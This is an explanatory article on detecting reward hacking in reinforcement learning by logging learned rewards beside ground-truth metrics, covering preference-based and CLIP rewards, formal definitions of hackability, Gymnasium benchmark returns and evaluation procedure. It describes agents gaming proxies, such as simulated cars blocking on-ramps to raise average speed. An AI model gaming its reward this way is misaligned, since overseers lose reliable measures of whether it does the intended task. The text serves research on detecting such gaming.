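# Comparing Learned Reward with Ground-Truth Metrics to Detect Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning

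## What are a learned reward, a ground-truth metric and reward hacking?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. In CartPole, a standard practice problem, a pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and at every time step the agent observes how both are moving and pushes the cart left or right. The agent's policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action. An episode is one attempt, which starts with the pole upright and ends when it falls or time runs out. The environment gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the pole is still up, and the return is the sum of rewards over the episode, so a policy that balances the pole for 180 steps has a return of 180. Many algorithms also discount rewards, multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ for some γ slightly below 1. Training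 adjusts the policy π to raise its average return, J(π).

A learned reward is computed by a trained model, which can be used when the goal is hard to write as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples. A hand-written formula would capture these goals only roughly, and an agent could score well on it without doing the task. A learned reward is still a proxy, a measure that stands in for the real goal during optimisation. A ground-truth metric, such as the environment's own reward, a success rate or a human judgement, measures the intended task independently of the learned reward, and the agent does not train on it. Researchers who record both during training are mostly looking for reward hacking, where the learned return rises through behaviour that does not serve the task,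 or harms it.

### Where learned rewards come from

Christiano and colleagues used comparisons. Contractors watched pairs of video clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network assigns a reward to every observation and action, and R₁ and R₂ are the sums of those rewards over the two clips. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons that resembles the Elo ratings of chess, turns the sums into a predicted choice:

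P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Equal sums give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Training then minimises the cross-entropy between predictions and answers, summed over all the comparisons collected:

loss = −Σ [ μ₁ log P(clip 1 preferred) + μ₂ log P(clip 2 preferred) ]

Here μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0 if the contractor chose clip 1, and both are 0.5 for a tie. If the network gives one clip a lead of 2, the comparison adds about 0.13 to the loss when the contractor agrees and about 2.13 when the contractor disagrees, so confident mistakes have the most influence on the fit. In this experiment, the reward network and the policy were trained together, and contractors kept comparing new clips of the policy's latest behaviour.

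A reward can also be learned from demonstrations. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish an expert's behaviour from the agent's. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) describes a loop in which the agent acts, the discriminator updates on expert and agent data with a cross-entropy loss, and the policy updates on a reward such as −ln(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's probability that the behaviour came from the expert. A step with D = 0.9 receives a reward of 2.30, and a step with D = 0.1 receives 0.11.

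When imitation succeeds completely, the discriminator can only guess, and D settles at 0.5 everywhere, as the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains. This reward is then ln 2, about 0.69, on every step. A half-trained agent facing a weak discriminator could easily earn more, so a higher reward on a plot doesn't necessarily mean better imitation. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) notes that GAIL's rewards might not correspond to a true reward, although they can still make the agent behave like the expert.

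Vision-language models can provide a reward without any data from the task. *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) used CLIP, a pretrained pair of networks that maps images and sentences to vectors in one shared space. The reward was the cosine similarity between the vector for a rendered image of the simulator's current state and the vector for a prompt such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". In CartPole, this reward peaked when the pole was upright. In MountainCar, where a car has to get up a hill, the reward was poorly shaped until the researchers gave the scene more realistic textures.

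### Why the two numbers need not agree

A reward based on cosine similarity cannot exceed 1 per step, while CartPole gives exactly 1 per step, so the two returns should not be expected to match. When a reward is learned from comparisons, the data also leave part of it undetermined. The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on R₁ − R₂, the difference in total reward between two clips, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the probability if the clips are of equal length. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, accordingly conclude that pairwise data identify only differences in reward. Partly for this reason, Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to zero mean and constant standard deviation.

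Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what an infinite supply of comparisons can determine about a reward, including its scale. If the labeller never errs, their answers reveal only an order, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number preserves that order. If the labeller errs in exactly the Bradley-Terry pattern, with a known sensitivity β multiplying the returns, the error rate reveals how large the differences in return are, which fixes the scale. In practice nobody knows β, and doubling every reward while halving β predicts the same answers. The formula above sets β to 1 by convention, so the size of a fitted reward partly reflects how consistent the labellers were.

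Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best. Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change the best policy unless all episodes have the same length. For example, CartPole gives a reward of 1 per step. Subtracting 2 makes this −1, so the best policy is to drop the pole as soon as possible.

A much larger family of changes is safe. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, a potential, to each state, and add to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ the term

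γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give the short derivation. Over an episode of T steps, with discounting, every intermediate potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the total comes to

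γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The policy doesn't affect the starting state s₀. The other term vanishes in an endless episode if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. In episodes that end, it vanishes if Φ is zero at terminal states, a condition given in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Shaping then shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so the policies' ranking doesn't change. For example, if the starting state in CartPole has a potential of 50, the shaped return is 50 below the original for every policy.

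With potential-based shaping, an agent also gains nothing by going around a loop. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps around the loop may carry positive shaping rewards. Their discounted sum still reduces to the same boundary term, however. By contrast, if an agent gets a bonus for each step towards a goal and no penalty for steps away from it, it can collect the bonus forever by walking back and forth. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known shaping "bugs" to rewards that are not potential-based.

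A learned reward is probably wrong if it orders policies differently from the true reward, for example if policy A has a higher learned return than policy B but a lower true return. A gap between the two returns, such as a learned return of 40 beside a true return of 180, is not evidence of a wrong reward, and neither is a steady offset between their curves.

### Two definitions of reward hacking

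Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made that disagreement the definition. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A pair of reward functions is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ can raise the return under one and lower it under the other. For example, suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic ranks cleaning the attic (proxy 1, true 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true 2), so the pair is hackable. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable because it never reverses the true ranking, although it scores some policies equally when the true reward does not.

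Such luck depends on the robot having only eight possible plans. Skalse and colleagues proved that on the set of all policies that may randomise their actions, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant across policies. A policy's average return is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. In the space of those visit counts, each non-constant reward has one direction in which average return rises fastest. Unless two rewards share that direction, some small change in visit counts raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. Any set of policies whose visit counts can vary in every direction includes two policies that differ by such a change. For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues proved that non-trivial unhackable proxies exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*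 (2026) added a missing condition to that result, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.

Two saved copies of the policy can prove that the learned and true rewards are a hackable pair. If the learned return rose from one copy to the other while the true return fell, each by more than the noise in its estimate, the copies are the π and π′ of the definition. This proof has limited value, since nearly every imperfect reward is hackable, and Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. But the two return curves also show that training actually reached such policies. If the curves show no such policies, the rewards may still be hackable, because the curves cover only the policies that training passed through. A true return that goes flat while the learned return climbs does not meet the definition, because both inequalities are strict.

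Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, find this test too strict and also indiscriminate. The exact negative of the true reward is hackable, yet nobody would have chosen it as a proxy. They start instead from a base policy, some existing way of behaving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the base policy:

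J_true(π) < J_true(π_base)

One of their cases is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars travel among human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, the proxy is average speed, and the base policy imitates human driving. The two rewards are correlated under human driving. The optimised cars learned to block the on-ramps, so that highway traffic flowed freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. True reward, in thousands, fell from −2.28 to −57.38. Human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on a ramp, so the correlation had never covered that behaviour. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that the definition lets proxy and true reward differ by any amount in situations the base policy never reaches.

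On a plot, this definition adds a horizontal line at the base policy's true return. Suppose that line is at 100, and the true return rises to 180 and then falls to 140 while the learned return keeps rising. The policies at 180 and 140 satisfy Skalse's inequalities, but by Laidlaw's standard no hacking has occurred until the true return drops below 100. The correlation must be measured separately on the base policy's behaviour, because it can't be computed from two curves of episode totals.

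Whether a policy counts as hacked depends heavily on the choice of base policy. For a language model, the model before reinforcement learning is a natural choice. A control agent that starts from random movements sets the threshold so low that a thoroughly hacked policy may still exceed it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that the base policy is a free parameter, so falling below a good one need not mean harm, and that a single threshold cannot separate a slight shortfall from a disastrous one. They add that hackability does not establish whether the trained policy is beneficial or detrimental. Both objections seem right, and they are a reason to report how far the true return fell, and from what level, along with any verdict of "hacked".

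### Training on one signal and logging the other

Training updates the policy using only the learned reward, while a separate routine computes and logs the ground-truth metric. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as ordinary practice, on the grounds that reward hacking is a daily problem in the field and real task metrics must stay separate from the training reward.

Someone with a trustworthy true reward would normally just train on it, so researchers study learned rewards on tasks where the true reward is known but hidden from the agent. Christiano and colleagues did this with Atari games and simulated robots, using the hidden rewards to score the result. In some runs, a program replaced the human and always preferred the clip with the higher hidden reward. The agent then received information about the hidden reward only through comparisons free of human error,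 so a lower score than training directly on the true reward points to the learning method or to too few comparisons. Results with human labellers are harder to interpret, because people may favour something other than what the benchmark scores. On some tasks, human feedback even beat training on the true reward, perhaps because people rewarded useful intermediate steps.

When a task has no known reward, people have to judge the results. Rocamonde and colleagues could score CartPole and MountainCar automatically, but for a kneeling humanoid, one author watched the recordings and labelled how many time steps showed the pose. This is slow and open to bias, so benchmarks with known rewards are appealing. But benchmarks are biased too, because they include only tasks whose reward somebody could write down. The rewards in Christiano's robotics tasks were simple functions of distances, positions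 and velocities. A learned reward that tracks those closely may still fail on a task like cooking scrambled eggs, where the reward is hard to write down.

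## Which ground-truth metrics are used in control and humanoid tasks?

Many control benchmarks come from Gymnasium, a free library of simulated tasks whose built-in rewards can supply the true return. A return is hard to interpret without knowing the task. A return of 1,000 is impossible in CartPole, where the maximum is 500. In Hopper, a one-legged robot earns about 1,000 by standing still for a whole episode. In Humanoid, the robot reaches 1,000 after roughly 200 steps, even if it then falls over.

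### Returns in Gymnasium

A CartPole episode ends early if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart reaches the edge of the display. Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, a page of Gymnasium's official documentation, lists a limit of 500 steps for the current version and a reward threshold of 475, the return at which the task counts as solved. The older version stopped at 200 steps, so a return of 200 is a perfect score in papers that use that version but a mediocre one in papers that use the current version.

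MountainCar has two versions with very different reward scales. In the version with three discrete actions, the car loses 1 point per step until it reaches the flag, and Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* gives a limit of 200 steps. Nearly every failure returns −200, whether the car never moved or stopped just short of the top, so a policy could improve a good deal before this metric changed. For the version with continuous actions, Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous* describes a reward that subtracts 0.1 times the squared action at each step and adds 100 at the goal. A policy that does nothing scores 0, which is higher than the score of a policy that applies force but never reaches the goal.

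The remaining tasks use MuJoCo, a physics simulator, to model jointed bodies. An action is a set of torques, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. All of these tasks except HumanoidStandup reward forward velocity, which is the distance covered in a step divided by the step's duration. The sum of this term over an episode equals the total distance divided by the duration of one step, so a return can be converted into metres.

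HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional runner with a front leg and a back leg. Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* lists a step of 0.05 seconds and a single deduction, a control cost of 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques. The episode never ends early. EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)*, which documents a separate implementation of these tasks, gives HalfCheetah a threshold of 4,800. To reach it, the cheetah must run at least 240 metres in 50 simulated seconds.

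Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d also earn 1 point for every step on which the body is "healthy", meaning that its height and tilt are within set limits. By default, the episode ends when the body is unhealthy. Each step lasts 0.008 seconds in both tasks, so each metre forward is worth 125 points. Farama Foundation's *Hopper* gives a threshold of 3,800 points for solving the task. A Hopper that stays up for the full 8 seconds earns 1,000 points for doing so and has to hop about 22 metres to earn the rest. EnvPool lists a threshold of 6,000 for the same task, so whether a Hopper has "solved" it depends on the library.

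Ant, a four-legged robot, has the same bonus of 1 but a much heavier control cost. Farama Foundation's *Ant* gives the weight on squared torques as 0.5. Full torque on all eight joints subtracts 4 points per step, so an ant that thrashes in place scores well below zero.

Results from different versions of a task are not strictly comparable. According to Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, the walker's two feet had different friction until version 5 made them equal. Ant omitted its contact-force penalty by default in version 4 and includes it in version 5. Before version 5, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid also gave the health bonus on unhealthy steps, which matters a lot if the researcher has switched off early endings but hardly at all when a fall ends the episode.

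Humanoid's return is the easiest to misread. The goal in Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* is to walk forward as fast as possible without falling. The robot earns 5 points for each step with its torso between 1 and 2 metres high, plus 1.25 times its forward velocity, minus small penalties for torque and contact. Standing still for 1,000 steps earns nearly 5,000 points, and walking at 1 metre per second earns only about 6,250. A return curve that climbs to 5,000 may therefore mean only that the robot has learned to stay upright.

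HumanoidStandup uses the same body but starts it lying on the ground. Farama Foundation's *Humanoid Standup* describes a reward equal to the torso's height divided by the duration of a step, plus 1, minus penalties for torque and impact. The episode never ends early, and height counts at every step, so getting up sooner gives a higher return. With the documented step of 0.05 seconds, holding the torso at 1.2 metres would give a return of about 25,000 per episode. Published returns are often above 100,000, so the code probably divides by a much shorter time.

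The robotics library mjlab multiplies every reward term by the step's duration by default, according to mujocolab's documentation. Over 1,000 steps of 0.02 seconds each, a constant reward of 1 therefore sums to 20 instead of 1,000.

### Bounded and normalised scores

The DeepMind Control Suite, another widely used set of MuJoCo tasks, keeps its reward between 0 and 1 at every step, so the return from a standard 1,000-step episode lies between 0 and 1,000. Many of its rewards use a tolerance function, which equals 1 while some quantity is inside a target range and falls towards 0 outside it. The humanoid walking task multiplies such terms for head height, an upright torso, small torques and a horizontal speed of at least 1 metre per second. A humanoid sliding along the floor therefore scores close to 0 at any speed. However, the speed term never drops below one sixth, so a humanoid that stands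 perfectly still can score about 167.

HumanoidBench, a benchmark built around a simulated Unitree H1 robot, scores walking in much the same way, from posture, effort and forward speed. These terms measure little of the robot's style of movement. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), scripted robots that hopped while facing backwards or rocked in place still earned at least 75% of the reward on HumanoidBench's walking and crawling tasks.

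Gymnasium's own returns can also be put on a common scale. D4RL, a collection of recorded data from these and other tasks, does this with two reference policies, one that acts at random and one expert:

normalised score = 100 × (J − J_random) / (J_expert − J_random)

J is the true return of the policy under test. For HalfCheetah, the reference returns are about −280 and 12,135, so EnvPool's threshold of 4,800 becomes a score of 41. For Hopper, they are about −20 and 3,234, so Gymnasium's threshold of 3,800 becomes 117. Two policies that have just "solved" their tasks can therefore have very different normalised scores. The scale compares a policy with one particular expert rather than with the best possible performance.

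In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this score to compare reward models trained on crowdsourced preferences. The labels came from 100 people who often disagreed. The PrefMoE model combines four sub-networks that can specialise in different criteria. The researchers used each reward model to assign rewards to a fixed set of recorded behaviour, trained a policy on the result, and ran that policy in the simulator to measure its true return.

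On Hopper data from a partly trained agent, a policy trained with a simple reward network that judges each step separately got a normalised score of 27.5, and one trained with PrefMoE got 85.8. These correspond to raw returns of about 875 and 2,770. Standing still for a full episode would earn about 1,000, or a score of 31, so the weaker policy did worse than standing still, which isn't clear from the normalised score alone. On one Walker2d dataset, PrefMoE reached 108.4, above both the reference expert and a policy trained on the true reward with the same algorithm.

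In AntMaze, an ant has to find its way through a maze and earns a reward of 1 only at the goal. The formula's reference values are 0 and 1, so the normalised score is the percentage of episodes in which the ant reaches the goal. PrefMoE scored 44.8 in the large maze.

### Success rates

A success rate is the share of episodes that meet a fixed condition. In Meta-World, a benchmark of tasks for a simulated robot arm, the environment returns at each step whether the condition holds, for example whether a drawer is closed. A paper has to specify whether success at any step counts or only success at the end, since an arm can push an object into place and then knock it away.

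Success rates are easy to understand, but estimating them precisely takes many episodes. Yuan and colleagues ran 10 evaluation episodes after every 5,000 training updates on Meta-World, so the success rate in each evaluation is a multiple of 10%. If a policy's true success rate is 75%, the standard error of one evaluation is about 14 percentage points, and averaging over their five random seeds reduces it to about 6. On the window-closing task, four reward models led to success rates between 72.8% and 75.4%, which are best treated as a tie.

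### Tracking errors

In legged locomotion, the robot usually receives a command such as "forward at 1 metre per second", and the natural metric is how closely it obeys. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MAPL*, trained a simulated four-legged robot entirely on preferences from a large language model. The model compared recordings of the robot's states separately for velocity tracking, stability and smoothness. To measure the result, the researchers converted the velocity error into a score between 0 and 1:

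score = exp(−‖v_command − v‖² / 0.25)

Perfect velocity tracking scores 1. An error of 0.1 metres per second scores 0.96, an error of 0.5 scores 0.37 and an error of 1 scores 0.02. Larger errors all score close to 0, so a robot that is somewhat out of control scores almost the same as one that is completely out of control. A second score with the same shape covers turning speed.

Chen and colleagues made the stairs, hills and obstacles harder as the robot improved, and multiplied its score by (d + 1)/D, where d is the current difficulty level, counted from 0, and D is the number of levels. With ten levels, a robot that scores 0.9 on the fifth gets a weighted score of 0.45, and one that scores 0.6 on the tenth gets 0.60. The weighted score is a reasonable measure of overall ability, but it can rise while tracking gets worse, which is confusing for anyone who reads it as accuracy.

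They also measured the plain velocity error for different commands, which avoids the distortion from the exponential and the difficulty weights. They averaged velocities over 20-step intervals in a 500-step run, so a robot that lurches too fast and then too slow within an interval can look accurate.

The velocity score is strictly a ground-truth metric only for policies that were not trained on it, such as MAPL's. The comparison policies were trained on an expert's hand-written reward, which contains both velocity scores along with eight other terms for things like joint torques and collisions. MAPL matched or beat those policies on a measure they had optimised directly, which is a stronger result than it would be on a measure that neither had optimised.

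The learned return is less informative in this experiment. MAPL's reward at each step is the change in a learned preference score since the previous step. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the last score minus the first, as with potential-based shaping, so an episode's learned return contains almost no information about how the robot moved in between.

Motion imitation replaces the command with a recorded movement, often from a human performer. The standard metric is the average distance between each joint of the simulated body and the same joint in the recording:

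error = (1/N) Σⱼ ‖pⱼ − p̂ⱼ‖

Here N is the number of joints, pⱼ is the position of joint j in the simulation and p̂ⱼ is its position in the recording. The result, usually in millimetres, is averaged over time. If one hand of a 24-joint body is 600 millimetres out of place and every other joint is perfect, the error is only 25 millimetres. Some papers first subtract the position of the pelvis, so that the metric measures pose and doesn't penalise drift across the room. Others compare joint angles.

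A discriminator-based reward, as in GAIL, may favour the right style of movement without requiring the policy to keep pace with the recording. A correct step taken half a second late then produces a large tracking error, unless the researchers first align the two sequences in time. Tracking error can also be misleadingly low if measurement stops when the body falls, because the average then excludes the worst frames. It therefore needs to be reported with a success rate.

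The table lists the main metrics. Sums are over the steps of an episode, v is forward velocity, a is the action vector and dt is the duration of a step.

| Metric | Formula | Range or typical scale | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole return | Σ 1 | Up to 500 | Wobbling and drifting within the limits |
| MountainCar return, discrete | Σ (−1) until the flag | −200 to below 0 | Progress that stops short of the flag |
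| MountainCar return, continuous | 100 at the goal − 0.1 Σ a² | About −100 to just under 100 | Time taken |
| HalfCheetah return | Σ (v − 0.1‖a‖²) | No fixed ceiling; D4RL expert 12,135 | Whether it runs on its feet or its back |
| Hopper and Walker2d return | Σ (1 + v − 0.001‖a‖²) | About 1,000 standing still; D4RL experts 3,234 and 4,592 | Quality of gait |
| Ant return | Σ (1 + v − 0.5‖a‖² − contact cost) | About 1,000 standing still; EnvPool threshold 6,000 | Which way the body faces |
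| Humanoid return | Σ (5 + 1.25v − 0.1‖a‖² − contact cost) | About 5,000 standing still | Quality of gait, use of the arms |
| HumanoidStandup return | Σ (height/dt + 1 − 0.1‖a‖² − impact cost) | Often above 100,000 | Whether the body is balanced on its feet |
| DeepMind Control return | Σ r, with r between 0 and 1 | 0 to 1,000 | Which requirement the policy failed |
| HumanoidBench walking return | Σ (posture × effort × speed) | 0 to 1,000 | Which way the robot faces, natural movement |
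| D4RL normalised score | 100 × (J − J_random)/(J_expert − J_random) | 0 for random, 100 for the expert; can go beyond both | How the policy earned the return |
| Success rate | Successes / episodes | 0 to 100% | Near misses, speed, force |
| Velocity-tracking score | exp(−error²/0.25) | 0 to 1 | Effort, smoothness, collisions |
| Velocity-tracking error | ‖v_command − v‖ | 0 m/s upwards | The same, and lurching if averaged |
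| Joint tracking error | Mean distance to the recorded joints | 0 mm upwards | Single bad joints, frames after a fall |

### A case with and without a known reward

In the CLIP experiments by Rocamonde and colleagues, CartPole and MountainCar came with ground-truth rewards, but the researchers had to change the tasks before they could use those rewards to evaluate a learned one. An ordinary CartPole episode ends when the pole falls, so an agent that receives any positive reward will learn to balance the pole to keep collecting it. Even a meaningless constant would therefore have looked like a perfect learned reward.

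They therefore removed the early endings. They gave a negative reward for dropping the pole and a positive one for reaching the mountain top, presumably just for scoring, since the agents trained on CLIP's reward instead of the environment's. In MountainCar, the car also stayed at the goal once it arrived, so its later actions couldn't affect the result. Under most reward settings, agents trained on CLIP's reward then reached a 100% success rate in CartPole and in MountainCar with realistic textures. Training failed with MountainCar's original graphics.

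For the humanoid, the researchers chose eight poses and wrote a one-sentence prompt for each. They mistakenly describe the standard task of Gymnasium's Humanoid as standing up, with a reward based on the height of the body's centre of mass. The documentation shows that Humanoid rewards walking forward, while HumanoidStandup rewards height. This error doesn't affect their results, because they used neither reward to judge the poses. But Humanoid episodes begin with the body upright, so their "standing up" task required the robot to stay on its feet, whereas HumanoidStandup requires it to get up from the floor.

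Neither built-in reward could have judged most of the other poses. A robot sitting in the lotus position has its torso below 1 metre, which Humanoid treats as a fall. The author who rated the recordings watched 100 trajectories per task, each 100 steps long, and estimated whether the robot had held the pose for 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 steps. A trajectory counted as a success if the robot performed the task for at least half of the steps. (A figure caption says more than 50 steps, which would exclude the middle group.)

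The rater followed written criteria. Kneeling required both knees on the floor and a stable balance, hands on the chest did not count as hands on hips, and arms that touched without crossing did not count as crossed. The success rates were:

- kneeling, lotus position, standing up, arms raised and side splits: 100% each
- hands on hips: 64%
- standing on one leg and arms crossed: 0% each

All 100 trajectories for a task came from one saved policy, the one with the highest CLIP reward across four training runs. A result of 100 out of 100 is good evidence that this policy succeeds at least 97% of the time by the rater's standard, but it doesn't show how often training produces such a policy. Because the rater judged only the saved policy, the experiment has no ground-truth curve to compare with the CLIP reward during training.

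Picking the policy by its learned reward makes this a fair test of that reward, because any exploitation should be worst where the reward is highest. For crossed arms, the policy with the highest CLIP reward never succeeded. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP could not distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing. They also suspect that the humanoid's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible, in which case the 0% success rate on that task is not evidence against the reward.

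The success rate was also sensitive enough to compare set-ups. For kneeling, it was 36% with Humanoid's original graphics and camera, 91% with more realistic textures, and 100% when the camera was also fixed. The size of the CLIP model had an even larger effect. Policies trained with the three smaller models all scored 0%, while those trained with the largest scored 100%. Yet the EPIC distance between CLIP's rewards and human labels of single images shrank smoothly as model size increased, so the success rate did not reflect improvements in the reward until they were enough to make the robot kneel.

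Using a single rater avoids the problem of conflicting preferences. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated users with different preferences about how the robots in HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d should move, so there was no single true return. They used three measures of social welfare, each of which combines the results for all users into one number. The choice of measure can decide which policy ranks higher. For example, if two users rate policy A at 10 and 2 and policy B at 5 and 5, A has the higher average, but B is better for the user who is worse off.

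### Hidden scores when language models write the reward

Several recent systems have a language model write the reward as code. The best known is Eureka (2024). *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes the loop that Eureka and its successors share. The language model receives a description of the task and often the environment's source code, but not the environment's own reward. It writes candidate reward functions in Python, and the system trains a policy on each and keeps the most promising candidates for the model to revise. These rewards are proxies computed by ordinary code rather than learned, but they can be compared with the hidden benchmark score just as a learned reward can be compared with the true return.

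In one run on Meta-World's button-pressing task, Eureka's language model wrote eight reward functions. The best produced a policy with 89% success, and the worst produced one with 0%. Eureka kept the best function and gave the model feedback on how its parts had changed during training.

The search here used the success rate to choose the reward, though not to train any policy, and this makes the success rate a weaker check on the result. The highest of eight noisy scores tends to overstate the quality of the winner, which a fresh evaluation of the final policy would correct. Over many rounds, the search may also find rewards that exploit flaws in the benchmark score itself, and correcting for that would require a different metric.

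Some methods choose rewards without using the ground-truth score. RDA has a vision-language model rate task completion from video frames instead. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* built two new methods on RDA that differ only in how they rank candidates. ERA-S uses the environment's own reward, and ERA-U uses the vision-language model's rating. Across 21 tasks, ERA-S came first and ERA-U second, ahead of the earlier methods in the comparison. The order was the same without the four Meta-World tasks used to tune ERA-U. ERA-U's score is the more trustworthy of the two as a ground-truth metric because the method didn't use that score to choose rewards.

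Two of the researchers also watched videos of the trained policies and rated whether each had completed its task. Their ratings agreed well with the benchmark score on Meta-World (correlation 0.78) but only weakly on HumanoidBench (0.26). The HumanoidBench score depends on forward speed, which is hard to judge by eye when the gait is poor.

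## How are the two curves recorded and compared?

Researchers usually keep the true reward away from the agent during training by using a wrapper, a layer of code between the environment and the agent. The simplest kind, documented in Gymnasium's *Reward Wrappers*, applies a function to the environment's reward before the learning code receives it. The *Developer Guide* for imitation, a Python library for learning rewards and policies, describes a wrapper that replaces the environment's reward with a learned one. The original reward goes into the info dictionary, a set of extra values that accompanies each step and that ordinary learning algorithms ignore. A callback in imitation logs the average learned reward during training.

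The full procedure has five steps:

1. Train the policy on the learned reward, and have the wrapper store the true reward at every step.
2. Save a checkpoint (a copy of the policy) at regular intervals, along with the reward model if that is changing too.
3. Run every checkpoint for the same number of episodes from the same random seeds, and store the states, actions and true rewards.
4. Sum the learned reward and the true reward over each stored episode, then average over episodes.
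5. Plot both averages against training time, with a separate pair of lines for each training run.

Even when the code keeps the two rewards separate, an agent that sees the screen could read the true reward from it, because Atari games display the score. Christiano and colleagues replaced the score with a black background, and they also hid the speedometer in one game and the count of enemy ships in another. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, also blanked the score. Both teams hid the ends of episodes from the agent too, because episode endings can give away the task, as in CartPole. The logging code still needs to know when a game ends to compute a score per game.

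Episodes collected during training are a poor substitute for step 3, because a running average over recent episodes mixes several versions of the policy and usually includes exploration noise. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) instead started every policy in a run from the same 500 initial states. This pairs the comparisons, which reduces noise. Suppose returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 100, and two checkpoints run for 50 episodes each. With independent starting states, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 20. If they share starting states that tend to be easy or hard for both, and their returns have a correlation of 0.8, it is about 9. The benefit is smaller in tasks where slight differences in behaviour soon make two episodes unrelated.

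Both sums should come from the same episodes, but in published plots they sometimes don't. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) trained agents to find objects in a simulated house and open apps on an emulated phone. The reward was 1 when a CLIP model classified the agent's goal as reached. They plotted the CLIP return from training and the true return from held-out evaluation tasks. The researchers attributed the steady gap between the curves to CLIP's errors, but unfamiliar goals in the evaluation tasks could account for part of it.

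For the horizontal axis, control researchers mostly use environment steps. Research on language models often uses the KL divergence from the initial policy π₀, which measures how far the policy has moved rather than how long it has trained:

KL = average of [ log π(a|s) − log π₀(a|s) ]

The average is over states and actions that the trained policy π produces. If both policies draw a torque from a bell curve with standard deviation 0.5, and their means are 0.5 apart, the KL divergence is 0.5 per step. Plotting against KL divergence makes runs with different learning rates easier to compare, because they may reach the same divergence after very different numbers of steps. This axis suits control tasks less well, because a policy that starts from random movements has to change a lot before it can do anything useful. The KL divergence from a bell curve is also infinite for a policy that always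 picks a single torque.

Averaging over runs can hide reward hacking. If four runs end with a true return of 700 and a fifth falls to 100, the mean is 580, which looks like a mild decline, and the median is still 700. Christiano and colleagues averaged five runs on robotics tasks and three on Atari for their programmed-label curves, but showed a single run for human labels. Ibarz and colleagues plotted both returns for one run per game, which makes individual failures easy to see but doesn't show how common they are.

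### Synthetic labellers

Christiano and colleagues used a synthetic labeller, a program that answered preference questions from the hidden reward. It declared a tie if both clips had the same total reward. In the longest labelling schedule that Ibarz and colleagues used, a synthetic labeller compared 6,800 pairs of 25-step clips. These clips covered at most 340,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, or less than 1%.

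When the labels are synthetic, the hidden reward that generates them can also supply the true curve, so the two curves should agree if learning works. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a low score with synthetic labels can only happen because the reward model fits the data badly or the agent fails to maximise the learned reward. With human labels, mistakes and differences of opinion about the task can also contribute to a gap between the curves.

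A synthetic labeller is an optimistic substitute for a person because it never makes a mistake. Ibarz and colleagues measured error rates of 5% to 10% in their human labels, and they also ran experiments in which the program erred at a set rate. The synthetic labels also show only which clip is better, not by how much, so comparing a clip worth 10 with one worth 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 with 100.

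The labeller's reward may also differ slightly from the plotted one. Both teams hid the ends of episodes in their Atari experiments and, in every game except Pong, added a penalty for them to the labeller's reward. The plotted game score omits this penalty, so even a reward model that reproduced every label would not match the score exactly.

### When the learned reward changes scale

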